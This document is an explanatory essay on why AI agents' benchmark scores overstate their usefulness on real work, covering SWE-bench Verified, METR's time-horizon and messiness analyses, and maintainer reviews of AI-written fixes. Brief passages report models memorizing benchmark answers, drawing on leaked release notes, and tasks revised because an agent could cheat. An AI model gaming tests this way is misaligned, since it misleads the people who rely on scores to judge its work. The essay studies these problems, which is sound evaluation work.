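# What real-work evaluations show about AI agents with high benchmark scores

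## What a benchmark score says and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Many current benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software. After each command, it reads the result and chooses its next step, until it submits its work. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and other companies rely on them when deciding what to buy, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

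In 2025 agents did well on the standard benchmarks, but that October the best of them completed only 2.5% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a client's standard. Experienced programmers in a randomized trial by the evaluation group METR also worked more slowly with AI than without it. The contrast has since narrowed. The product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

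### How SWE-bench Verified works

Coding agents have usually been measured on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task begins with a real "issue", a bug report or change request that someone posted about one of twelve open-source Python projects. A programmer then wrote a fix, which the project's maintainers accepted along with some tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and all of the project's code as it was before the fix, and it has to edit the files to resolve the issue.

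The agent never sees the tests used to grade its edit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of them. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so an edit that passes them has presumably solved the problem. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so an edit that fails any of them has broken something else. The agent gets credit only if its edit passes every test in both sets.

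In one task, a user of sympy, a library for symbolic algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs kernS on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any sound repair will pass. Other tasks in the original 2023 SWE-bench were much less fair. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that an option had no effect. The hidden test required a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which the programmers had settled on in a discussion that the agent could not read. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks for such faults, with three people on each task, and discarded 68.3% of them. The 500 tasks in the Verified set come from those that remained.

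GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that time, solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks. The testing company Vals AI ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which has results up to September 1, 2026. Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing 15 tasks. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores so close to 100% cannot distinguish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports 96.0%, averaged over five trials.

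### The model and the software around it

A language model by itself only produces text. The software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps is called a scaffold, or sometimes a "harness". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a simple scaffold on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action, sees the output, gets a reminder of how much text it may still read and write, and takes the next action. It has a command line and two tools for editing files, but no network access. Epoch also deletes each project's later history from the test machine, because that history contains the human fix.

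A score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold with only a command line, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The Codex run cost about half as much per task and averaged under two minutes, compared with seven for the minimal scaffold, so the difference may be partly due to how long the model worked. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of the same benchmark, Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models scored 4 to 25 points higher in Codex than in a bare command-line scaffold. The spread was even wider in 2024, when, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. The maintainers of SWE-bench now publish a separate ranking in which every model runs with only the command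 line, in addition to the main leaderboard of whole systems.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through the scaffold, budget, tools and prompts. In the results, weak elicitation is indistinguishable from a weak model. When Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Studies of real work have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because ordinary users seldom spend days tuning a setup.

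### Why the tasks are short and a program grades them

Developers want to test every new model, often several times, and compare the result with last month's. That is practical only if grading is automatic, done by a program, such as a set of software tests, or by another AI model. Vals AI recorded a cost of $1.29 per task for Opus 5, so running all 500 tasks costs about $645, and nobody has to read the code.

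This convenience limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Each task must come with everything the agent needs, and someone must be able to specify beforehand what counts as a right answer. Both conditions get harder to meet as the work gets longer, because a large piece of work usually has many acceptable forms and a fixed test covers only some of them. The screeners of SWE-bench Verified estimated that 455 of its 500 tasks would take a skilled developer less than an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. The tasks also come from a narrow range of projects. Simon Willison, a programmer who went through the data, counted 231 tasks from the web framework Django and 75 from sympy, which together make up about three fifths of the benchmark.

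In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho says that researchers track progress where it is easy to measure, on "clean" tasks with a definite end, and then generalise to messy, open-ended work. He compares this to searching under a streetlight.

The alternative is holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the deliverable as a whole, meaning the finished files a client or employer would receive, is usable as it stands. A human judge can notice that a chart is correct but unreadable, or that a report answers the wrong question. But human judges are slow and expensive, and they may disagree with each other. Epoch AI suggests borrowing institutions that already judge human work, as AI developers did when they relied on the established marking of proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Journals and writing competitions could serve similarly.

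### Epoch's three reasons why scores outrun practical effect

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI passes human scores on one benchmark after another while its economic effect seems to grow more slowly. They give three reasons, all to do with how people build and use benchmarks.

*Benchmarks measure AI against earlier AI.* Their makers usually choose tasks that separate the newest models from previous ones, and seldom ask how well a competent employee would do. Pigott (2026) selected the final 100 tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a coding benchmark from November 2026, for their difficulty to current models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. The same model would have scored higher on easier tasks and lower on harder ones. Neither this score nor the 97.0% on the older benchmark measures how much of a programmer's job a model can do.

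*Benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade.* This matters because agents are not as good at other work. Hong and colleagues tested leading models on their own organisation's work. The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that require judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

Developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark. Models can also learn a benchmark's tasks without anyone intending it. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are public, and models learn from public text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests of whether models from three developers, including OpenAI, had memorized the tasks. For at least some tasks, every model tested could reproduce the human fix or word-for-word details of the issue.

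In 2025, Epoch AI offered different explanations, which concern the workplace more than the test. It argued that results from software tasks may not carry over to other fields, that real work requires more reliability than the headline figures are based on, and that real tasks depend on context. For example, a language model can write a plausible email faster than any person. But to answer one about a job offer, it would need information that better writing skills can't provide, such as whether the recipient wants the job and what is in their calendar.

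In early 2025, the best models could complete, in half of their attempts, software tasks that take a skilled human about an hour. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, and on METR's fitted curve it also cut the feasible task length by a factor of four, to 15 minutes. If the curve held up to a 99% success rate, or odds of 99:1, the length would fall to about 36 seconds. METR warned that it had too little data at such extremes. Human testers also failed about half of the hour-long tasks, although Epoch attributed many of those failures to boredom, missing expertise or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. The one-hour figure is long out of date, but a similar reduction should apply to any task length measured at a 50% success rate.

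### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim that people draw from it, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. A high mark on a written test of road signs is good evidence that a learner driver knows the signs, but poor evidence that the learner can park a car. Marking the test more carefully would not make it better evidence of parking ability.

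Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% is strong evidence that it can write edits that pass the hidden tests of these 500 tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model can repair faults in code it has not seen before. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the tasks that one of its older models did not solve consistently. It found that 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable human. Yet Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82.

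Memory is a likely explanation for many of these passes, though lucky guesses might account for some, and the auditors may have been too strict. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, while OpenAI's count implies at least 16%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes for the name of a parameter that the issue never called for. But Opus 5 still scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks are harder and fewer solutions have leaked, according to Anthropic. Memory alone could hardly explain that score, so the model can evidently repair a great deal of code, though the 97.0% probably overstates how much.

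### Three claims that need different studies

The claim that agents can do people's jobs is further away again, and in discussions of it people often mix up three separate propositions.

A high benchmark score can show that a model is able to produce a good deliverable. Researchers test this by giving a model and a professional the same instructions and files, then asking experts to compare the two results without knowing which is which. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations, works this way. By early 2026 the best models had matched professionals on it, while the economic effects remained muted, as Epoch AI pointed out. Both can be true because, in this kind of test, someone else has already decided what to make and collected the material.

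Another claim is that an agent can replace a worker on a whole project, which is automation in the strict sense. The appropriate test is to give an agent the full brief for a project that a client paid for and have human judges decide whether the client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index does this, and partial success doesn't count. In tests by Hong and colleagues, the best models met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work on average, yet an employer would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks. Even fully automating a project is less than automating a job. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, where staff would shift to asking good follow-up questions during the recording if a model wrote better questions than they did.

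The remaining claim is that a person works faster with AI. Uplift is the change in a person's speed or output when they are allowed to use AI, and the best way to measure it is a randomized trial. Researchers randomly choose which tasks or people are allowed AI, then compare the times or output. METR ran a trial of this kind with programmers.

None of these results determines the others. A draft that isn't good enough to deliver can still help its user if instructing the model, checking its work and fixing its mistakes take less time than doing the whole task alone. Sometimes they take more. Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The result was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to start from scratch.

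## METR's analysis of messy tasks

In March 2025, METR tried to measure how much worse AI agents do on messy tasks. The analysis is part of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which is better known for introducing the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The messiness analysis depends on this measure. Messy tasks also tend to be long, so isolating the effect of messiness requires accounting for length.

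### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

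METR then measured how long the tasks take skilled people. Its staff timed themselves on the shortest ones, and contractors with about five years' experience on average did the rest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), so a very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable timing. Each model attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

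The last step is to fit a logistic curve for each model, which relates its chance of success p to the logarithm of the human time t. The formula can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% point.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Its odds of success were four times as high on tasks a quarter as long, so β is very close to 1 and the odds are h divided by t. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people nine minutes, so the curve gives the model odds of 59 to 9 on that task, a success probability of 87%. The probability is 51% for a 56-minute task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and 11% for an eight-hour task, speeding up a program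 that tests trading strategies.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR then put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

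So tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Task length still predicts average success well within METR's suite, but it does not predict failure on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### The sixteen factors

Contractors who read many of the agents' runs for METR repeatedly found two weaknesses. Agents often could not tell whether their solution was right when they had no test to run. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, with each probe counting against the agent. Agents also failed to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file documenting an interface, but the agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

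To find out whether this was a general pattern, the researchers listed 16 properties that they thought were common in real work, rare in benchmarks, and likely to affect agents' performance.

| Factor | When a task has it |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from a real problem or represents a whole real task, and nobody has cut it down to an easier piece |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
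| Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage to the score in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | Things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | The agent cannot easily tell its own effects from others, as when a computer system sometimes slows down by itself |
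| Scoring not fully automatic | A program alone cannot settle the score |
| Unstated purpose | Work can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unstated scoring | The agent does not know everything it will be scored on, which leaves the best course uncertain |
| Exploitable weakness | An opponent takes advantage of poor play |
| No means of checking | The agent must do real work to find out whether its answer is right |
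| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others as events unfold, or run several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

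For example, a small language model that meets its accuracy target but takes a minute to produce each word would fail to serve an unstated purpose of the task.

Two METR contractors and one researcher marked whether each factor was present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. They did not mark the tasks that take seconds. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. Each factor adds one point, whether it is an opponent who punishes every mistake or the need to build a small tool. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

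### How much mess lowered success

For each task, Kwa and colleagues compared the observed success rate with the rate predicted from the task's length alone, then fitted a straight line to the differences against messiness scores. The slope was −0.081, so each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate roughly 8.1 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251).

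The paper is unclear about whether the 8.1% drop per messiness factor is in percentage points. In one place it defines the difference as observed minus expected success, and in another it divides that difference by the expected rate. If a task's length predicts a 50% success rate, one extra factor would lower it to about 42% under the first definition and 46% under the second.

The effect adds up over several messiness factors. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be expected to solve a one-hour task of average messiness (3.2) half the time. If the task's messiness rose to the maximum of 8, the success rate would fall by 39 points to 11% under the plain-difference definition, the same rate the curve gives for a tidy eight-hour task. Under the other definition, it would fall to about 31%, as if the task had become a little more than twice as long. Both conversions are rough, and the paper offers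 the straight line only as an approximation. If the line were extended toward tasks as messy as writing a research paper, it would soon predict success rates below zero.

The true effect may be smaller, at least for later models. The researchers chose factors that they believed gave the models of the time trouble, and they acknowledge that this probably makes messiness look more harmful than it is. They also expect the adjustment to work less well for models released long before or after the study.

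Mess that slows people down may not make a task harder for a model, as METR found in an experiment on a single task. The task was to find a fact in a collection of files, and the instructions said it was in "the AR report". In the messier version, METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer said which report held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 50% of its runs instead of 34%. In the tidy version, o1 tended to search for the exact words "AR report", find nothing because the document was really called the "ARA report", and guess. Without that hint, it searched more widely.

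### Level and trend

METR also asked whether agents were improving more slowly on messy work. It divided the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves from the start of 2023 to the newest models in the study. The messier half had lower scores throughout but showed no sign of a plateau.

This does not contradict the regression. What an employer could hand over to an agent today depends on the agent's current performance, while the trend determines how long a shortfall will last. Across the whole suite, the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon on some kind of messy work is one eighth of the horizon on tidy tasks, it is three doublings behind, so agents would reach any given task length about 21 months later on the messy work. That delay would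 stay the same as long as both horizons kept doubling every seven months.

An error in the trend affects forecasts far more than an error in the current horizon. Under the paper's simple extrapolation, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after the release of o1. Halving o1's measured horizon delays that by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8 years. Forecasters can therefore tolerate a large error in the current horizon, but it is too unreliable a basis for deciding what to delegate this week.

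But the evidence for equal trends comes from a narrow range of tasks. The average task has about three of the 16 messiness factors and the messiest has eight, so even the messier half is fairly tidy. Kwa and colleagues say that their tests could detect large differences in trend, and that progress may still be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

### Objections to the task set

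All the tasks in the 2025 suite had automatic grading, none required the agent to work with other people or agents, and very few punished a single mistake. The regression can hardly estimate the effect of features that almost never occur in its data, though some of these most clearly separate a job from a benchmark task. Most tasks were also in software. METR says on its results page that later work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

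In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin accepts that METR was open about these limits but thinks it emphasized the wrong result. No model in the 2025 paper scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are closer to real engineering. The argument has some force against people who quote the time horizon as if it applied to any job. But messier tasks are also longer, and the 30% figure isn't adjusted for length, so some of the low score comes from length rather than mess.

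Witkin also doubts that the scores reflect skill, because some of the tasks are public. About a third of HCAST tasks have published solutions. Of the 35 task families that Witkin could confirm were in METR's suite, 11 had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. These may have been in models' training data. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then determined the leading models' horizons. Most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train for anyway. Succeeding at one or two more of the 14 could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

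The human times are also open to challenge. METR recruited mostly through its staff's professional networks and paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin objects that slow workers earned more, and that only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. METR did not comment before the article appeared, but its published material addresses part of his criticism. On its results page, METR concedes that the times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the contractors, like the agents, lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. In the original paper, METR reports an error in the opposite direction, which is that it counted only successful attempts, making long tasks especially look shorter than they are.

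A small METR experiment shows how much background knowledge matters. METR had both contractors and the engineers who maintained its code try to resolve five open issues in that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One maintainer fixed a missing-folder error in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. The agents did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The simplest issue was to add comments to ten files, which a maintainer did in under five minutes, but three models failed it in about 30 attempts. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 59-minute horizon would equal 3 to 12 minutes of an experienced employee's time. METR now compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project.

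Defenders of the graph often reply that a constant error in the human times leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the error may not be constant. If experts would save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true growth would be slower. METR had tested its trend by adding random noise to the human times, and by using only the fastest or only the slowest person on each task, and found the results largely unchanged. However, adding random noise doesn't test for an error that grows with task length. The issues from METR's own code are the closest thing to a direct check, and they show no such growth. Contractors took 14 to 18 times as long on three five-minute issues, but only about five and a half times as long on a 20-minute one. This check covers only four issues, though, and the contractor's work on the longest still needed changes before METR could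 use it.

The trend in horizons is thus better supported than their level, but neither measures performance in ordinary jobs. METR acknowledges this limit, describing its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and adding that agents' results drop substantially under holistic grading.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

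The new suite substantially changed some models' time horizons. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grew about sevenfold a year instead of a little under fivefold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The trend therefore also depends on which tasks are in the suite, even when they all come from the same collection and are similar in character. This makes it harder to assume that quite different work would follow the same trend.

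METR also later found a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation had included a penalty that kept it from finding the best-fitting values of h and β. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026.

By then, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated by the best models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking that number literally. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements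 above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days and criticizes METR for not testing the commercial coding products Claude Code and Codex, which had improved greatly during 2025. However, METR's results page lists both among the scaffolds METR can choose for a model.

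### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

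Two of the new tasks are far too open-ended for a test script to mark. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. How much that result reveals depends on how many proposals by human researchers the same staff would have accepted. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also gives a likely reason why models do better at coding and mathematics than at tasks like these. Much of the recent progress in those two fields came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a program can check success at once, and no program can do that for the choice of a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

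*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published a day after METR's update, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations were based on benchmark scores, not METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more ways than messiness, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of messiness. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This covers only four months at one company, but if it continues, horizons on real work are growing more slowly as well as being shorter. METR's 2025 comparison of messier and tidier tasks had given no reason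 to expect slower growth.

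## Code that passes its tests but would not be accepted

Two METR studies of code give direct evidence of how far agents' results drop under holistic grading. In the *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python tool for testing software. The maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

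### Fifteen submissions and no merges

The agent never saw the tests the maintainers wrote for their own solutions, and METR excluded runs in which it found those solutions online. In 38% of the remaining runs (plus or minus 19 points), the agent's code passed every test. The curve for the model's 59-minute time horizon predicts a 43% success rate on a task of average length, so these issues were not unusually hard for it.

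METR staff then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 issues. They asked whether the project could add the submitted code to its codebase without substantial further work. None of the 15 submissions met that standard, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Fault | Among the 4 submissions that passed the tests | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
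| Major parts have no adequate tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of 9 (two tasks needed none) |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 | 7 |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. One issue asked for a function that cuts up a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several symbols. The agent's function passed the maintainers' tests and did the same job as theirs. But it was more verbose, did not use the project's existing counting function, and added needless checks on its inputs. The submission also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

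The estimated time to repair a submission averaged 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that passed. The latter is about a third of the time maintainers had needed for a whole issue. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

The finding about test-passing code rests on only four submissions. If half of all such submissions were mergeable, there would be a one in 16 chance that all four were unmergeable. The setup may also have worsened the agent's results. METR used a basic scaffold, and its prompt never mentioned documentation. The prompt did include an instruction to run the project's formatting checks, yet 11 of the 15 submissions had formatting or type errors. Both projects are mature and strict, and agents may do better in projects with looser standards.

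### Maintainers review SWE-bench fixes

METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger and used real maintainers as judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a maintainer can merge, reject or send back.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes to 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

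The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had merged years before, without being told which fixes were human and which were AI-written. This blinding matters because reviewers may favor a patch they believe a human wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone and Camporese (2026) had people choose between two AI-written patches, then told them, falsely, that a human had written one. Most ignored this, but there were signs that some switched to the supposedly human patch. METR's maintainers could still have guessed who wrote a fix from its style, or remembered a human one.

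The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers vary, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50% after the adjustment. METR did not adjust the test scores, because every human fix passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models' fixes passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged fixes for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

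The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human fixes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. At the low end, 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points. It would also shrink if the maintainers had recognized some human fixes and approved them with little scrutiny. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, where one person did all the reviews.

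Pickiness over small details doesn't explain the result. METR also asked how close each fix was to being mergeable, and counted every fix above 80% as a success. About 85% of human fixes met this lower standard. More of the AI fixes succeeded under it too, but relative to the human fixes they again did only about half as well as expected from their test results.

METR favoured the agents by asking the maintainers not to penalize missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the August study. The maintainers also could not run their projects' usual automatic checks and had to rely on METR's word that the fixes had passed a set of tests.

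METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The 8-minute figure is harsh because it uses the unadjusted decisions, under which only 68% of human fixes were accepted. SWE-bench tasks also cover too narrow a range of lengths to estimate a horizon precisely.

### First drafts against finished work

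The agents had one attempt each, while people who contribute to open-source projects usually revise their code after reviewers comment on it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that merged fixes often resulted from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR was therefore comparing the agents' first drafts with finished human work. A fairer comparison would use people's first drafts or let the agents respond to reviewers' comments, and it would probably show a smaller gap.

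METR accepts this and does not claim that agents cannot pass review. It thinks better prompts and other elicitation could remove many of the faults. But the study shows that a test score overstates how many fixes a maintainer could merge without changes. Someone has to spend time on the rest, even if only to write comments for the agent.

### Why scores can rise without acceptance

A maintainer wants code that works, but also code that other people can read, that reuses what the project already has, and that will survive later changes. Tests cover mainly the first of these. If a fix that fails the tests is never acceptable, then

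P(accepted) = P(passes tests) × P(accepted, given that it passes)

In METR's data, about 58% of fixes passed the tests, and maintainers would accept about 40% of those, or 23% of all fixes. Training a model on test results, or choosing between versions of it by test score, raises only the first of these rates. Claude Opus 5 now passes the tests on 97% of SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would still accept 40% of passing fixes, they would accept about 39% of all its fixes on first review. Nobody knows whether the rate is still 40%, but it has probably risen.

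Some of METR's results fit this account. In the August study, submissions that passed the tests had poor documentation, formatting and test coverage about as often as those that failed. In the maintainer study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was hardly higher. Most of the additional passes were fixes that worked but were badly written.

The second factor can improve, however. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as those two models, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. Differences in training could plausibly explain this, but that is an inference, since neither study varied the training. In the August study, METR suggested that AI judges might one day score documentation and style well enough for the scores to be used in training. Developers could then optimize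 for part of the reviewer's standard, but this might leave a similar gap between the AI judge's assessments and a human reviewer's.

More accurate tests would not solve this problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that an independent judge disagreed with the tests' verdicts in 32.4% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, but in only 1.4% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with hand-written checks. DeepSWE's tests therefore measure much more accurately whether code works, but they don't measure whether anyone would want to maintain it.

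It is less clear whether acceptance has been growing more slowly than test scores. METR estimated that it grew 9.6 points a year more slowly, but this difference fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best of their time. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data, found that a constant acceptance rate fitted the later models better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. A handful of models is far too few to support that conclusion, which is also hard to reconcile with the improvement in code quality from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

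### Newer models on stricter standards

The closest successors to METR's study are benchmarks that grade code on what a reviewer would require. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects built 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what a mergeable solution must do. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a requirement that must be met before the code can be merged. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets.

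In one task, the agent must send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer had made this flaw a reason to reject the code.

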